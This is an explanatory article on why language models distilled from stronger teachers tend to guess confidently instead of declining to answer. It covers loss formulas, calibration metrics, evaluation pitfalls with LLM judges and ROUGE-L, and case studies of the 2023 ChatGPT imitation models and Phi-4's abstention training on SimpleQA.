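# Measuring factuality, calibration and abstention in distilled language models

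## Why a student model can learn to answer what it does not know

Distillation trains one language model, the student, to reproduce the outputs or output probabilities of another, the teacher, which is usually larger, more capable and more expensive to run. Developers have used it to teach small models to follow instructions, do mathematics and hold conversations. Facts transfer less well because a small model holds fewer of them. If the student is trained on a larger model's confident answers, it may learn to answer confidently without learning the facts behind those answers. It then hallucinates, which here means stating false factual claims as if they were true, on questions where abstaining (declining to answer) would have served the user better.

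A student model can learn to answer questions whose answers it does not know. An ordinary test score may not show this at all, partly because of how such models learn and partly because of what the score counts.

### Training and the three forms of distillation

Developers pretrain a language model on a very large body of text to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. The resulting base model assigns a probability to every possible continuation and has a good deal of factual knowledge, but it is not yet an assistant. Yoav Goldberg (2023) notes in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that a base model given a question might answer it or continue with more questions, since both occur in real text.

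Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on example prompts and responses. For a prompt *x* and a target response *y* of *T* tokens, the loss, which Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, set out in much this form, is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $p_S$ is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the target. The loss falls whenever the model puts more probability on the target's exact words. Whether the model had any means of knowing what those words assert does not enter into it. And the examples teach more than format: according to Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, SFT also shapes when a model answers, how much detail it gives and how confidently it presents its claims.

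The simplest form of distillation keeps this loss and has the teacher write *y*. It requires only the teacher's replies, so a developer can do it with paid access to someone else's model.

A second form uses the teacher's token probabilities. At each position the student trains towards the teacher's whole distribution over the vocabulary *V*, with a loss that Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, give as

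$$\ell_t = -\sum_{a \in V} p_T(a \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log p_S(a \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the teacher assigns a probability of 0.7 to one surname and 0.2 to another, the student is trained to match both. The student therefore picks up some of the teacher's uncertainty, but where the teacher is confident, the student is trained to be confident too, whether or not it knows the answer. This differs less from training on the teacher's text than it seems to, because replies sampled from the teacher give an unbiased estimate of the same distribution, as Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) points out.

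In both of these forms the student usually trains on text that it did not write. In use it has to continue from its own words, including early mistakes that the teacher would never make. On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the text while the teacher's probabilities correct it token by token. In the version that Thinking Machines describe, the student minimises the average, over its own text, of

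$$\log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

which is large wherever the student favours a token that the teacher finds unlikely. The company compares training on a teacher's text to watching a grandmaster play chess, and on-policy distillation to having a teacher grade each of your own moves.

On-policy training gives the student feedback on its own answers, but the formula suggests that this does not remove the knowledge problem. Suppose the student is asked an obscure question and begins "I don't know". A teacher that has the answer gives those words a low probability, so training penalizes the student for abstaining, even though abstaining was right for it. Training also penalizes the student for naming the wrong person, but that penalty does not supply the right name. Song and Zheng explain that the update raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to the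 probability the student already gives them. If the student never learned the name, most of the increase goes to other guesses.

### The imitation hypothesis

A model "knows" a fact, in the sense that matters here, if it can produce the fact reliably when asked. Take a teacher that knows the year in which some minor bridge opened and a student that does not. The teacher's reply is a plain "1887". The student's probability of giving the same reply is the probability that it attempts an answer at all, multiplied by the probability that it then hits on the right year. Say these are 0.5 and 0.02. The loss on the example splits into two parts (natural logarithms, leaving out the averaging over tokens):

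$$-\log(0.5 \times 0.02) = -\log 0.5 - \log 0.02 \approx 0.69 + 3.91$$

When a student is trained on a teacher's answer that gives the date of a bridge, the larger part of the loss can fall only if the student learns that date, which does not help it with the next bridge. The smaller part falls to zero if the student just stops declining to answer, and this change carries over to every similar question. No training example teaches the student to decline, because a teacher that knows the dates has no reason to do so. The student can therefore memorise some dates slowly, but it can learn very quickly to answer questions about bridges with a four-digit year. When asked about a new bridge, it gives a year without knowing the correct one.

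Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, explain that when a model lacks the knowledge to fit its training examples individually, it can still lower its total loss by learning the best "blind guess" for the whole group, a response that fits the group's typical target and ignores the particular question. They tested this by finetuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one version of the training data, the correct answers were spread evenly over A to D. In the other, the answers to questions unfamiliar to the model were half B and half C. Both finetuned models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions grew less familiar, the first model's answers moved towards an even spread over the four letters, and the second's towards half B and half C. A model's answers to unfamiliar questions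 thus depend heavily on the responses attached to the unfamiliar examples in its training data, and a more knowledgeable teacher attaches confident, specific answers to those examples.

### Where the idea came from

The argument is older than the current practice of distilling chatbots. Leo Gao's *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated* (2021) is about imitating human experts. Behavior cloning means training a model to maximise the likelihood of an expert's demonstrations, which is what SFT does. An expert with better common sense than the model seldom needs to ask for clarification; the clone asks just as seldom, though it needs to ask more. Gao's reasoning is short enough to give in full. The expert acts on some information *h* that the imitator cannot see, so the imitator can only match the expert's behaviour averaged over what *h* might have been:

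$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Sampling from this average is the same as drawing a value of *h* from the model's prior and then treating it as observed, so the model states a guess as confidently as an observation. Gao's main worry was that this "fails silently", with nothing in the output to show where the model filled a gap. Imitation can also fail when no information is hidden. A model that is worse at mental arithmetic than its demonstrator will copy how often the demonstrator uses a calculator, and so will use one too rarely.

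John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to chatbots in an April 2023 talk. As The Decoder reported, he pictured a pretrained model as containing a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads answers off the graph. A training example that gives the genre of *Star Wars* as science fiction teaches the model to look up the answer if the graph contains it. If the graph lacks the Han Solo spin-off film, an example that names it as *Solo* teaches the model to produce a title anyway. Neither the people who write the examples nor another model that generates them has access to the graph. Schulman therefore concluded that the Alpaca recipe, which trains a smaller network on the output of an OpenAI model, would teach that network to follow instructions but also to hallucinate more often.

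Goldberg wrote up the argument the same month, crediting Schulman, and limited it to questions that a model must answer from memory, which excludes summarising a supplied text or writing a story. If a model is trained on such a question without knowing the answer, it either memorises that one answer, which is harmless but not much use, or generalises and learns to make things up. Goldberg then applied this to the open models that developers were training on GPT outputs. Their base models probably know a different set of facts from OpenAI's, so the same problem follows.

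One reader of Goldberg's post objected that in OpenAI's own InstructGPT paper, models hallucinated less after SFT than base models did, and less than models trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback. That result is evidence against the claim that SFT always increases hallucination, but it covers closed-domain tasks, where the answer should come from a text in the prompt, and Goldberg had set those tasks aside. Another reader asked why fine-tuning all of a model's weights would not simply add the missing facts to the graph. It does add some, but *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that models learn new facts slowly in fine-tuning and hallucinate more as they learn more of them. Becker and colleagues have since reproduced the effect by varying only the share of known claims in otherwise identical data. On distillation in particular,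 *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that students picked up ChatGPT's style but not its factuality.

### When the teacher declines and the student knows

Gao and Goldberg both noted that the opposite mismatch can also occur. A teacher may decline a question because it lacks the fact, or because its developer trained it to be cautious, even though the student's pretraining covered the fact. The student then learns to decline questions it could answer. Gao thought this less dangerous, though it makes the model appear to know less than it does, and added that the same model can make both errors in different subjects.

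In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned models on trivia questions, with "I don't know" as the target answer for some of them. When they assigned those targets to questions unfamiliar to the model, it declined more often as test questions got harder for it. When they assigned the same number of targets without regard to familiarity, the model still declined, but no more often on questions it could not answer than on those it could. A student that copies its teacher's refusals should fall between these two results. Most facts obscure to the teacher are also obscure to the student, so the refusals help the student learn which questions to decline. But they do not cover the questions that only the teacher can answer, and there may be very many of those when the student is small and the teacher is large.

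### Three outcomes, three effects

A fact test can detect this only if it records each question as correct, wrong or not attempted. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, and the error rate is the share of all questions answered wrongly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's small reasoning models on SimpleQA, its test of short factual questions. The comparison does not examine distillation itself.

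| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini across all questions, but it also gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Of the questions each model attempted, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 46% right and o4-mini got 24% right.

When a student does worse than its starting model (the same model before distillation), at least three things may have happened. One is that it may have lost knowledge, so it now answers incorrectly, or doesn't answer, questions it used to get right. Fine-tuning can cause this loss without changing how willing the model is to answer. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught a model that "Bergadena", an invented city, is in Greece, and the model began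 to make errors about real cities such as Milan. Teaching it the same thing about a place with a code for a name did not cause such errors. They trace the forgetting to overlap between new facts and stored ones.

The student may instead give wrong answers to questions the starting model declined. This is the effect the imitation hypothesis predicts most directly, and it moves questions from the "not attempted" count to the "wrong" count. The remaining possibility is that confidence has stopped tracking correctness, which can happen without changing any of the three counts.

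Accuracy combines the first two effects and does not measure the third. For example, a starting model might answer 30 of 100 questions correctly, get 20 wrong and decline 50. During distillation it loses 4 of the facts it knew, and now gets those questions wrong. It also starts answering 40 of the questions it used to decline, and guesses 4 of them right. The student ends up with 30 correct answers, 60 wrong and 10 not attempted, so its accuracy is unchanged but it makes three times as many errors.

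Separating the effects therefore requires comparing responses question by question. The starting model also matters, because a base model that has only been pretrained does not consistently decline to answer, so a student that starts from one has few abstentions to lose.

### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. In the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use, 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should include 80 correct ones. Perfect calibration requires this at every level of confidence *p*:

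$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

No finite test can check every value of *p*, so the usual measure sorts answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo and colleagues credit to a 2015 paper by Naeini and others, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by their size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

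Here *n* is the number of answers, $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin *m*, acc is the share of them that are right and conf is their mean confidence. With 100 answers in three bins:

| Mean confidence | Answers | Share right | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 60% | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 30% | 0 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18. Most of it comes from high-confidence answers, which users are least likely to check.

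A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The model in the table gets 51 of its 100 answers right, so if it had given every answer a confidence of 0.51, its ECE would be zero. The ability to separate right answers from wrong ones is called discrimination. A common measure of it is AUROC, the probability that a correct answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one (0.5 is chance). ECE also normally covers only the questions a model attempts, so if a distilled student has stopped declining hard questions, its ECE includes questions that its starting model's ECE left out.

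*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts the methods for estimating a model's confidence without extra training into three families. The first uses the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of its answer. The second asks the model the same question many times and measures how much the answers agree. The third has the model state its confidence in words or as a number.

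Signals of a model's confidence can disagree badly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared them for gpt-4.1-mini on 50 questions from GPQA, a hard science test. Agreement between samples had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence. Yet stated confidence was the better guide to which answers to keep. With only 50 questions, the margins of error are wide enough that these rankings mean little. The safer finding is that no signal was reliable enough to use alone for deciding when a model should abstain.

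Confidence measured from token probability can depend on the text placed before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held the answers of five open models on four datasets fixed and changed only that text. Mean confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the change reversed whether token probability or stated confidence had the lower ECE.

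Distillation gives stated confidence and agreement between samples a further reason to differ. Stated confidence is text, and a student trained on a teacher's text can copy "I am certain" as easily as any other phrase. Agreement is harder to copy, because a student that does not know a date may well give a different year in each sample. If a student has learned only the teacher's manner, we would therefore expect its stated confidence to rise without a rise in agreement. Detecting this requires testing the student and its starting model on the same questions, with the same prompt and the same method of measuring confidence.

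## The ChatGPT imitation models of 2023, which judges liked and fact tests did not

In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned open language models on ChatGPT's replies and reported results close to ChatGPT's. The developers of one such model, Vicuna, put it at 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande and colleagues trained a series of these models and found that paid human raters liked their replies about as much as ChatGPT's. On most standard benchmark tasks, though, the fine-tuning brought the models little or no closer to ChatGPT, and it lowered their scores on a test of factual knowledge.

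The Berkeley group calls this training "model imitation" and uses "distillation" only when the trainer knows the teacher's architecture and training data. But their method, SFT on text the teacher generated, is the simplest form of distillation.

### The students and their raters

The imitation models started from three base models: GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion. The training data, ShareGPT-Mix, consisted of ChatGPT conversations that were already public. About 50,000 came from ShareGPT, a website where users post their dialogues. Another 27,000 replies came from HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers, and 10,000 exchanges came from chatbots on the messaging service Discord. Training runs used different amounts of this data, up to 150 million tokens.

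The data covered a wide range of requests, but few were factual questions. The researchers read 50 ShareGPT queries and classed 16% as general question answering and 31% as requests to generate text.

For the human evaluation, 71 crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared replies to 255 prompts that were not in the training data. Each rater saw one reply from ChatGPT and one from a student, unlabelled and in random order, and either picked the better one or called them equal. Three people rated each prompt, and the majority decided. The researchers left out prompts about code because crowd workers could not review them reliably. Raters judged overall subjective quality, and the task as described did not require them to check facts.

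The raters judged about 70% of the best students' replies to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. This figure includes ties, so a student that tied every comparison would score 100%.

GPT-4, as a second judge on the same prompts, showed the same trends with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT. Adding more imitation data soon stopped raising the ratings from either judge. Using a larger base model raised both the ratings and the benchmark scores, so the judges were detecting some real differences in quality.

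### What the fact test recorded

Natural Questions is a set of questions that people typed into Google, with short reference answers. The Berkeley group scored the students' answers by exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it is the same as a reference answer. They trained a second set of students on about 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT had generated in the style of the test.

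| Model | Before imitation | After broad imitation | After imitation on short factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17% | 10% | 22% |
| LLaMA 13B | 20% | 15% | 27% |

ChatGPT scored 31%. Broad imitation reduced the 7B model's correct answers by about two fifths and the 13B model's by a quarter, and more data of the same kind did not reverse the loss. The students also did no better than their starting models on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), HumanEval (programming) and GSM8K (school mathematics), and did worse on some of these.

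Gudibande and colleagues attribute this to scale. ChatGPT had learned far more in pretraining than LLaMA had, and a set of conversations roughly a thousand times smaller than a pretraining corpus could not make up the difference. Broad imitation did improve news summarisation, raising the 7B model's score from 22.1 to 28.7. A summary draws its facts from the article in the prompt, so a student model can improve at the task without learning new facts.

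### What the judges were responding to

To find out why the ratings and benchmark scores differed, the researchers compared the form of each student's replies with that of ChatGPT's replies to the same prompts. They used a second ChatGPT reply to each prompt to set a rough upper limit on similarity.

| Measure | LLaMA | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
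| Gives a list where ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Gives a summary paragraph where ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with ChatGPT's reply length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

By 150 million tokens, the students' answers resembled ChatGPT's in these respects almost as closely as ChatGPT's own answers resembled one another. The students learned the authoritative tone first, and had fully adopted it after 20 million tokens. This fits the imitation hypothesis, since the same tone suits every prompt.

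One example in the study shows how little of this depends on content. The question was how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. ChatGPT's answer, which the researchers marked as mostly correct, explained that actor-critic methods add a second network, the critic, which estimates how good a situation is and so makes learning more stable. The student's answer had the same layout, with an opening paragraph, a numbered list of differences and a closing sentence beginning "Overall". Its first point was that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, but standard REINFORCE has no critic. The researchers called the whole answer completely inaccurate, but a reader who has never studied reinforcement learning would have no reason to prefer either answer.

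### Why fluent errors get past a judge

Any reader can tell whether a reply is on topic, well organised and confident in tone, but to judge whether it is true, they must already know the facts or look them up. The student's answer on actor-critic methods would need at least four separate checks, and crowd workers paid about $15 an hour have little reason to do them.

An invented example shows how many errors this can hide. Suppose a student's reply contains a serious error in 60 of 100 comparisons and ChatGPT's never does. If raters notice one error in four, they mark the student down 15 times. In the other 85 comparisons they can judge only the style, which the student has copied. If they call all of those ties, 85% of the student's replies count as equal or better, although 60% of all its replies contain a serious error.

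A judge who does not know the facts can miss a false claim, and can also undervalue an answer that declines. "I don't know who designed that bridge" is short and obviously unhelpful. To prefer it to a confident paragraph that names the wrong engineer, a judge would have to know that the name is wrong. A student model that stopped declining and started guessing could therefore get higher ratings as its answers became less reliable, though the Berkeley study did not test this directly.

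Gudibande and colleagues recommended using domain experts as raters and writing harder prompts. They also took GPT-4's similar ratings as a sign that language models may share some human biases. Later work distinguishes models that judge facts poorly because they lack the relevant knowledge from those that have it but give it too little weight.

### Judges with and without a reference answer

The most direct evidence on the first reason comes from *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025). Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full answers. Another 40 questions, on mathematics and reasoning, came from MT-Bench, a common test of chatbots, with corrected reference answers. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human graders marked the 1,200 responses. Five of the models then acted as judges. In the paired version of the task, a judge saw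 one correct and one incorrect response and had to choose the correct one.

The researchers used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement with the human graders, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. They also knew which questions each judge had answered correctly itself.

| Judge | Judge had answered correctly, no reference | Judge had answered wrongly, no reference | Judge had answered wrongly, expert reference |
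|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge did much worse on questions it could not answer, and Phi-4 did no better than chance on them. Giving the judge an expert's answer as a reference restored most or all of the lost agreement. With a reference, the weaker Qwen 2.5 7B sometimes judged better than GPT-4o did without one. Having a judge write its own reference did not help on questions it could not answer. When GPT-4o did this, its agreement on the questions it had got wrong fell further, to 0.16.

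These judges date from 2024. Current models can answer many more of the questions, so they should need less help with them. But a distilled student is most likely to guess on obscure questions, and some of those will be obscure to the judge too.

Controlling for style does not give a judge the knowledge to tell which reply is true. The usual methods are to adjust scores statistically for length or to tell the judge to ignore presentation. Krumdick and colleagues told their judges to consider correctness alone, but GPT-4o still scored only 0.30 on questions it could not answer.

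Style control is better suited to judges that know the facts but do not use them. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) compared LLM judges' preferences with results on a large set of existing benchmarks. They found no correlation between those preferences and measures of world knowledge, safety or instruction following, and concluded that the judges put style ahead of factuality. This may partly explain GPT-4's judgments in 2023, since it very likely knew many of the facts that the small students got wrong.

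Newer judges are also unreliable in some settings. *Style over Substance* (Samanta, Shohan and colleagues) tested judges including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash on social conversations among several people and found kappas of about 0.11 to 0.17 with human judgments. Such conversations contain few facts to check, so the result is weak evidence about how well judges detect factual errors.

Reference answers help a judge only if they are correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges in the finance study had an average kappa of 0.69 when given an expert's reference and 0.46 when given none. The average fell to 0.21 when the researchers put deliberate mistakes in the references. Who wrote the reference mattered less, as the average was 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers once a person had confirmed them. References can easily contain accidental mistakes too. Of the 40 reference answers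 that GPT-4 originally wrote for MT-Bench, 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

Short factual answers are easier to grade than long financial ones. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a model judge that had the correct answer agreed with a human annotator on 98.0% of questions with one answer and 99.3% of questions with several. Tests such as SimpleQA rely on this kind of grading. When judges of this kind err, they tend to be too strict. In a sample of 624 answers, *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) counted 5 cases where a judge with references was too lenient and 66 where it was too strict, mostly because the reference list left out an acceptable answer.

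Giving the judge retrieved facts in addition to the references can correct many of these errors. The same study looked at 26 answers that its annotators considered right but the reference-based labels marked wrong. Judges with only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 on average, while judges that also had retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78.

### ROUGE-L and a factuality grade

Much research on distillation uses no judge and measures how far a student's reply overlaps with a reference text. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that the two share in the same order, not necessarily side by side. Dividing its length by the number of words in the reply gives the precision *P*, and dividing it by the number of words in the reference gives the recall *R*. The score is

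$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Take the reference "The bridge opened in 1887":

| Reply | Shared words | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1878 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 1887 | 1 | 0.33 |
| I don't know | 0 | 0 |

The false reply scores highest by far. The true reply scores less than half as much because it is short, and the reply that declines to answer scores zero.

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) compared ROUGE-L with human judgement. Three annotators labelled 200 answers that a Mistral model had given to Natural Questions. Following common practice, the paper treated any answer with a ROUGE-L score below 0.3 as a hallucination. This rule caught 96% of the answers that the annotators considered wrong, but only 40% of the answers it flagged were wrong. GPT-4o-mini, judging with three labels, also caught 96%, and 74% of the answers it flagged were wrong. The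 sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the gap between them is probably smaller on ordinary data.

On short answers, the main fault of ROUGE-L was that it marked correct replies as wrong. Such errors can distort other measurements. Janiak and colleagues tested how well a model's perplexity, which is higher when the model gives its own words lower probability, separates its right answers from its wrong ones. For Mistral on Natural Questions, perplexity's AUROC was 0.85 with labels from ROUGE-L and 0.58 with labels from the judge. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* compared six sets of hallucination metrics on the output of 37 language models and found that they also often failed to match human judgments.

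In *Distilling What Matters*, Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty (2026) propose a distillation method that changes its loss according to whether the teacher or the student is more confident, and that can skip a batch when the teacher is unusually uncertain and the student is not. Their main comparisons use ROUGE-L, which they write "is blind to hallucination," so they also had GPT-5-Mini grade each reply for factual correctness from 0 to 100.

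ROUGE-L and the factuality grade ranked five training losses in the same order on two GPT-2 students, but they disagreed about the best loss on a third student, OPT-125M. There, the new method had the highest average ROUGE-L (19.3, with 19.0 for the runner-up), but the runner-up had the better factuality grade (20.2, with 18.5 for the new method). Sengupta and colleagues also used ROUGE-L to choose which saved version of each instruction-following student to evaluate, so it influenced the factuality grades too.

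GPT-5-Mini received a reference answer with each reply, so its grades show whether the reply agrees with that reference. Without one, they would show only whether the reply agreed with information GPT-5-Mini had learned. The finance experiment suggests that grading without a reference works for familiar facts and fails for facts the judge hasn't learned. The grading prompt describes the references as trusted, but older OpenAI models wrote some of them (text-davinci-003 for one benchmark and gpt-3.5-turbo for two others). If a reference contains an uncorrected error, a student model can lose marks for a correct answer.

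The grade is also unsuitable for studying abstention, because its lowest band, 0 to 9, covers replies that are irrelevant, entirely fabricated or refuse the task. A student model that switched from declining to inventing answers could keep the same score. Janiak and colleagues likewise counted refusals as hallucinations, although their judge had labelled them separately.

### How far the 2023 result goes

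The drop on Natural Questions is the most striking result in the Berkeley study, but one of the hardest to interpret. Exact match gives no credit for "It opened in 1887" if the reference is "1887", and the student models had learned from ChatGPT to write in full sentences, so some of the lost points may be correct answers in the wrong form. Gudibande and colleagues themselves suspected a conflict between the conversational training data and the format of the benchmarks.

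The prompt did guard against this by asking for one or two words at most and giving three examples of short answers. However, the paper is inconsistent about the examples, since the caption to its results describes the test as having none. This matters because Janiak and colleagues found that examples generally narrowed the gap between ROUGE-L and a model judge, perhaps by bringing the answers closer to the expected format. Without a reference grader's marks for the students' answers, we can't tell how much of the fall was due to lost knowledge.

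An overly strict grader distorts a comparison mainly when it is stricter with some models than with others. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* points out that the direction of a grader's errors matters as well as their number. A base model tends to continue the pattern of the examples in its prompt, while a student trained on chat may not, so exact match would mark correct answers wrong mainly for the student.

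MMLU is better evidence because it was scored here by the answer letter to which the model gave the highest probability, so the phrasing of a reply could not affect the result. Broad imitation did not raise MMLU scores either. The finding that the students acquired ChatGPT's style without its knowledge therefore holds even if answer format distorted the size of the fall on Natural Questions.

Imitation does not always lower factual accuracy. The students trained on short factual questions gained 5 and 7 points on Natural Questions, and the 13B student came within 4 points of ChatGPT. The six thousand training questions can hardly have covered many of the facts in the test. More likely, they taught the models to give what they already knew in the short form that exact match rewards. However, ChatGPT wrote the questions after seeing samples from the benchmark's validation set, so some may have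 closely resembled test questions.

A model can also become more accurate while guessing more, but the study did not score abstention. The prompt asked for an answer of one or two words and did not mention declining, and "Unsure" would have scored zero, just like a wrong name. The starting models were base models that rarely abstained, so there was little abstention for imitation to reduce. The study gives good evidence that judges overlook factual errors, but it does not show whether imitation made the students answer questions they would otherwise have declined.

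The paper does contain one sign that students copy a teacher's refusals. On RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that tend to draw offensive continuations, the students became less toxic as imitation data increased. The paper attributes this to the students having learned to abstain as ChatGPT does. However, these refusals concerned offensive text, not facts that the students lacked.

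## Phi-4 on SimpleQA, where declining to answer lowered the score

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in late 2024, counts declined questions separately from wrong answers, unlike the Berkeley group's fact test. That December, Microsoft reported SimpleQA results for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model trained largely on synthetic text, with GPT-4o as its teacher. After the developers trained Phi-4 to decline questions it could not answer, its wrong answers fell from about 90% of the questions to about 16%, but its SimpleQA score also fell.

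### The questions and the grader

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Human annotators wrote each question to have a single answer that would not change over time, so they asked "which city" instead of "where". They could keep a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI models was wrong. For most of the work, all four replies came from versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, one came from GPT-3.5, to make the questions slightly easier and give the test some use on smaller models. A second annotator answered every question without seeing the first answer, and the team dropped the question if the two disagreed.

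A ChatGPT model grades each reply against the reference answer. A reply is correct if it contains the full reference answer and nothing that contradicts it, and incorrect if any part of it contradicts the reference answer, even tentatively. All other replies count as not attempted, including "I don't know" and advice to look the answer up. But a reply that declines to name Barack Obama's children and adds that he has three counts as incorrect, because he has two.

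For a single headline number, Wei and colleagues use an F-score, the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers among all questions, and correct answers among the questions attempted. If *c* is the share of all questions answered correctly and *a* is the share attempted, this comes to

$$F = \frac{2 \cdot c \cdot (c/a)}{c + c/a} = \frac{2c}{1+a}$$

### "I don't know" examples from the model's own failures

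Synthetic text made up 40% of Phi-4's pretraining tokens, and web pages rewritten by a language model made up another 15%, according to *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024). Phi-4 then went through supervised fine-tuning and two rounds of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies to the same prompt and makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse. In the second round, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo wrote some of the replies, and GPT-4o judged which were better. Abdin and colleagues argue that their methods go beyond distillation, since Phi-4 outscored GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions (56.1 to 50.6) and competition mathematics (80.4 to 74.6).

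Models did not learn facts as well from synthetic text. The team trained an experimental 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic text alone. It scored 12.1 points higher on a programming test than their previous model, Phi-3-medium, which was also trained on ordinary web text, but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. When web rewrites made up half of the training data, the drop on TriviaQA was 7.7 points. The team also reported, without giving a figure, that models trained only on synthetic text hallucinated more. They kept some ordinary web text in Phi-4's training data to supply knowledge.

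Without intervention, Phi-4 "would almost never admit to ignorance". When asked for the 297th highest ranked tennis player, it made up a plausible name. To change this, the developers took trivia questions from sources including TriviaQA and ran Phi-4 on each one several times to estimate how often it answered correctly. For each question, GPT-4o then wrote a correct answer, a refusal, an unanswerable variant of the question, and a refusal to answer that variant. For example, a question about when Amelia Earhart crossed the Atlantic might become one about an invented person named Edgar Greenwood.

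For SFT, the target was the correct answer if the base model was usually right and a refusal if it was usually wrong. The target for the unanswerable variants was always a refusal. The DPO pairs ranked a correct answer above a refusal wherever the base model was sometimes right, and a refusal above a wrong answer wherever it was sometimes wrong. Many questions must have met both conditions, so for those the pairs ranked a correct answer first, a refusal second and a wrong answer last. The pairs used only the first five tokens of each reply, which is about where a reply starts to answer or decline.

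GPT-4o wrote the refusals, but the questions that got them were chosen based on Phi-4's own record. In ordinary distillation, GPT-4o would have given its answer, and Phi-4 would have learned to give a name. Here the prompt told GPT-4o that it might well know the answer but should write what a model that didn't know it would say. The second experiment by Kang and colleagues likewise worked only when the refusals matched the gaps in the model's own knowledge. Refusal and safety examples together made up only about 1% of the pairs in the first DPO round and 5% in the second.

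### What happened on SimpleQA

Abdin and colleagues chart Phi-4's SimpleQA outcomes during post-training. OSS Report's *phi 4*, a profile of the model, gives the shares of questions answered wrongly and not attempted at the start and end, and the other rows below are calculated from those.

| | Base model | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Not attempted | 3.2% | 81.1% |
| Wrong | 90.0% | 15.8% |
| Correct | 6.8% | 3.1% |
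| Correct, of those attempted | 7.0% | 16.4% |
| F-score | 6.9% | 5.2% |

Phi-4 gave about twenty fewer wrong answers for each correct answer it lost. If it had declined questions at random, 7% of its attempts would still have been correct. The actual figure was 16%, which means about five of every six attempts were still wrong. Abdin and colleagues illustrate their method with a hypothetical model that ends up with 3% correct and 3% wrong, a much better result than Phi-4's. They also acknowledge that Phi-4 sometimes answered "Who is X?" with an invented biography when X was merely a plausible name, so what it learned from trivia questions carried over only partly to other requests.

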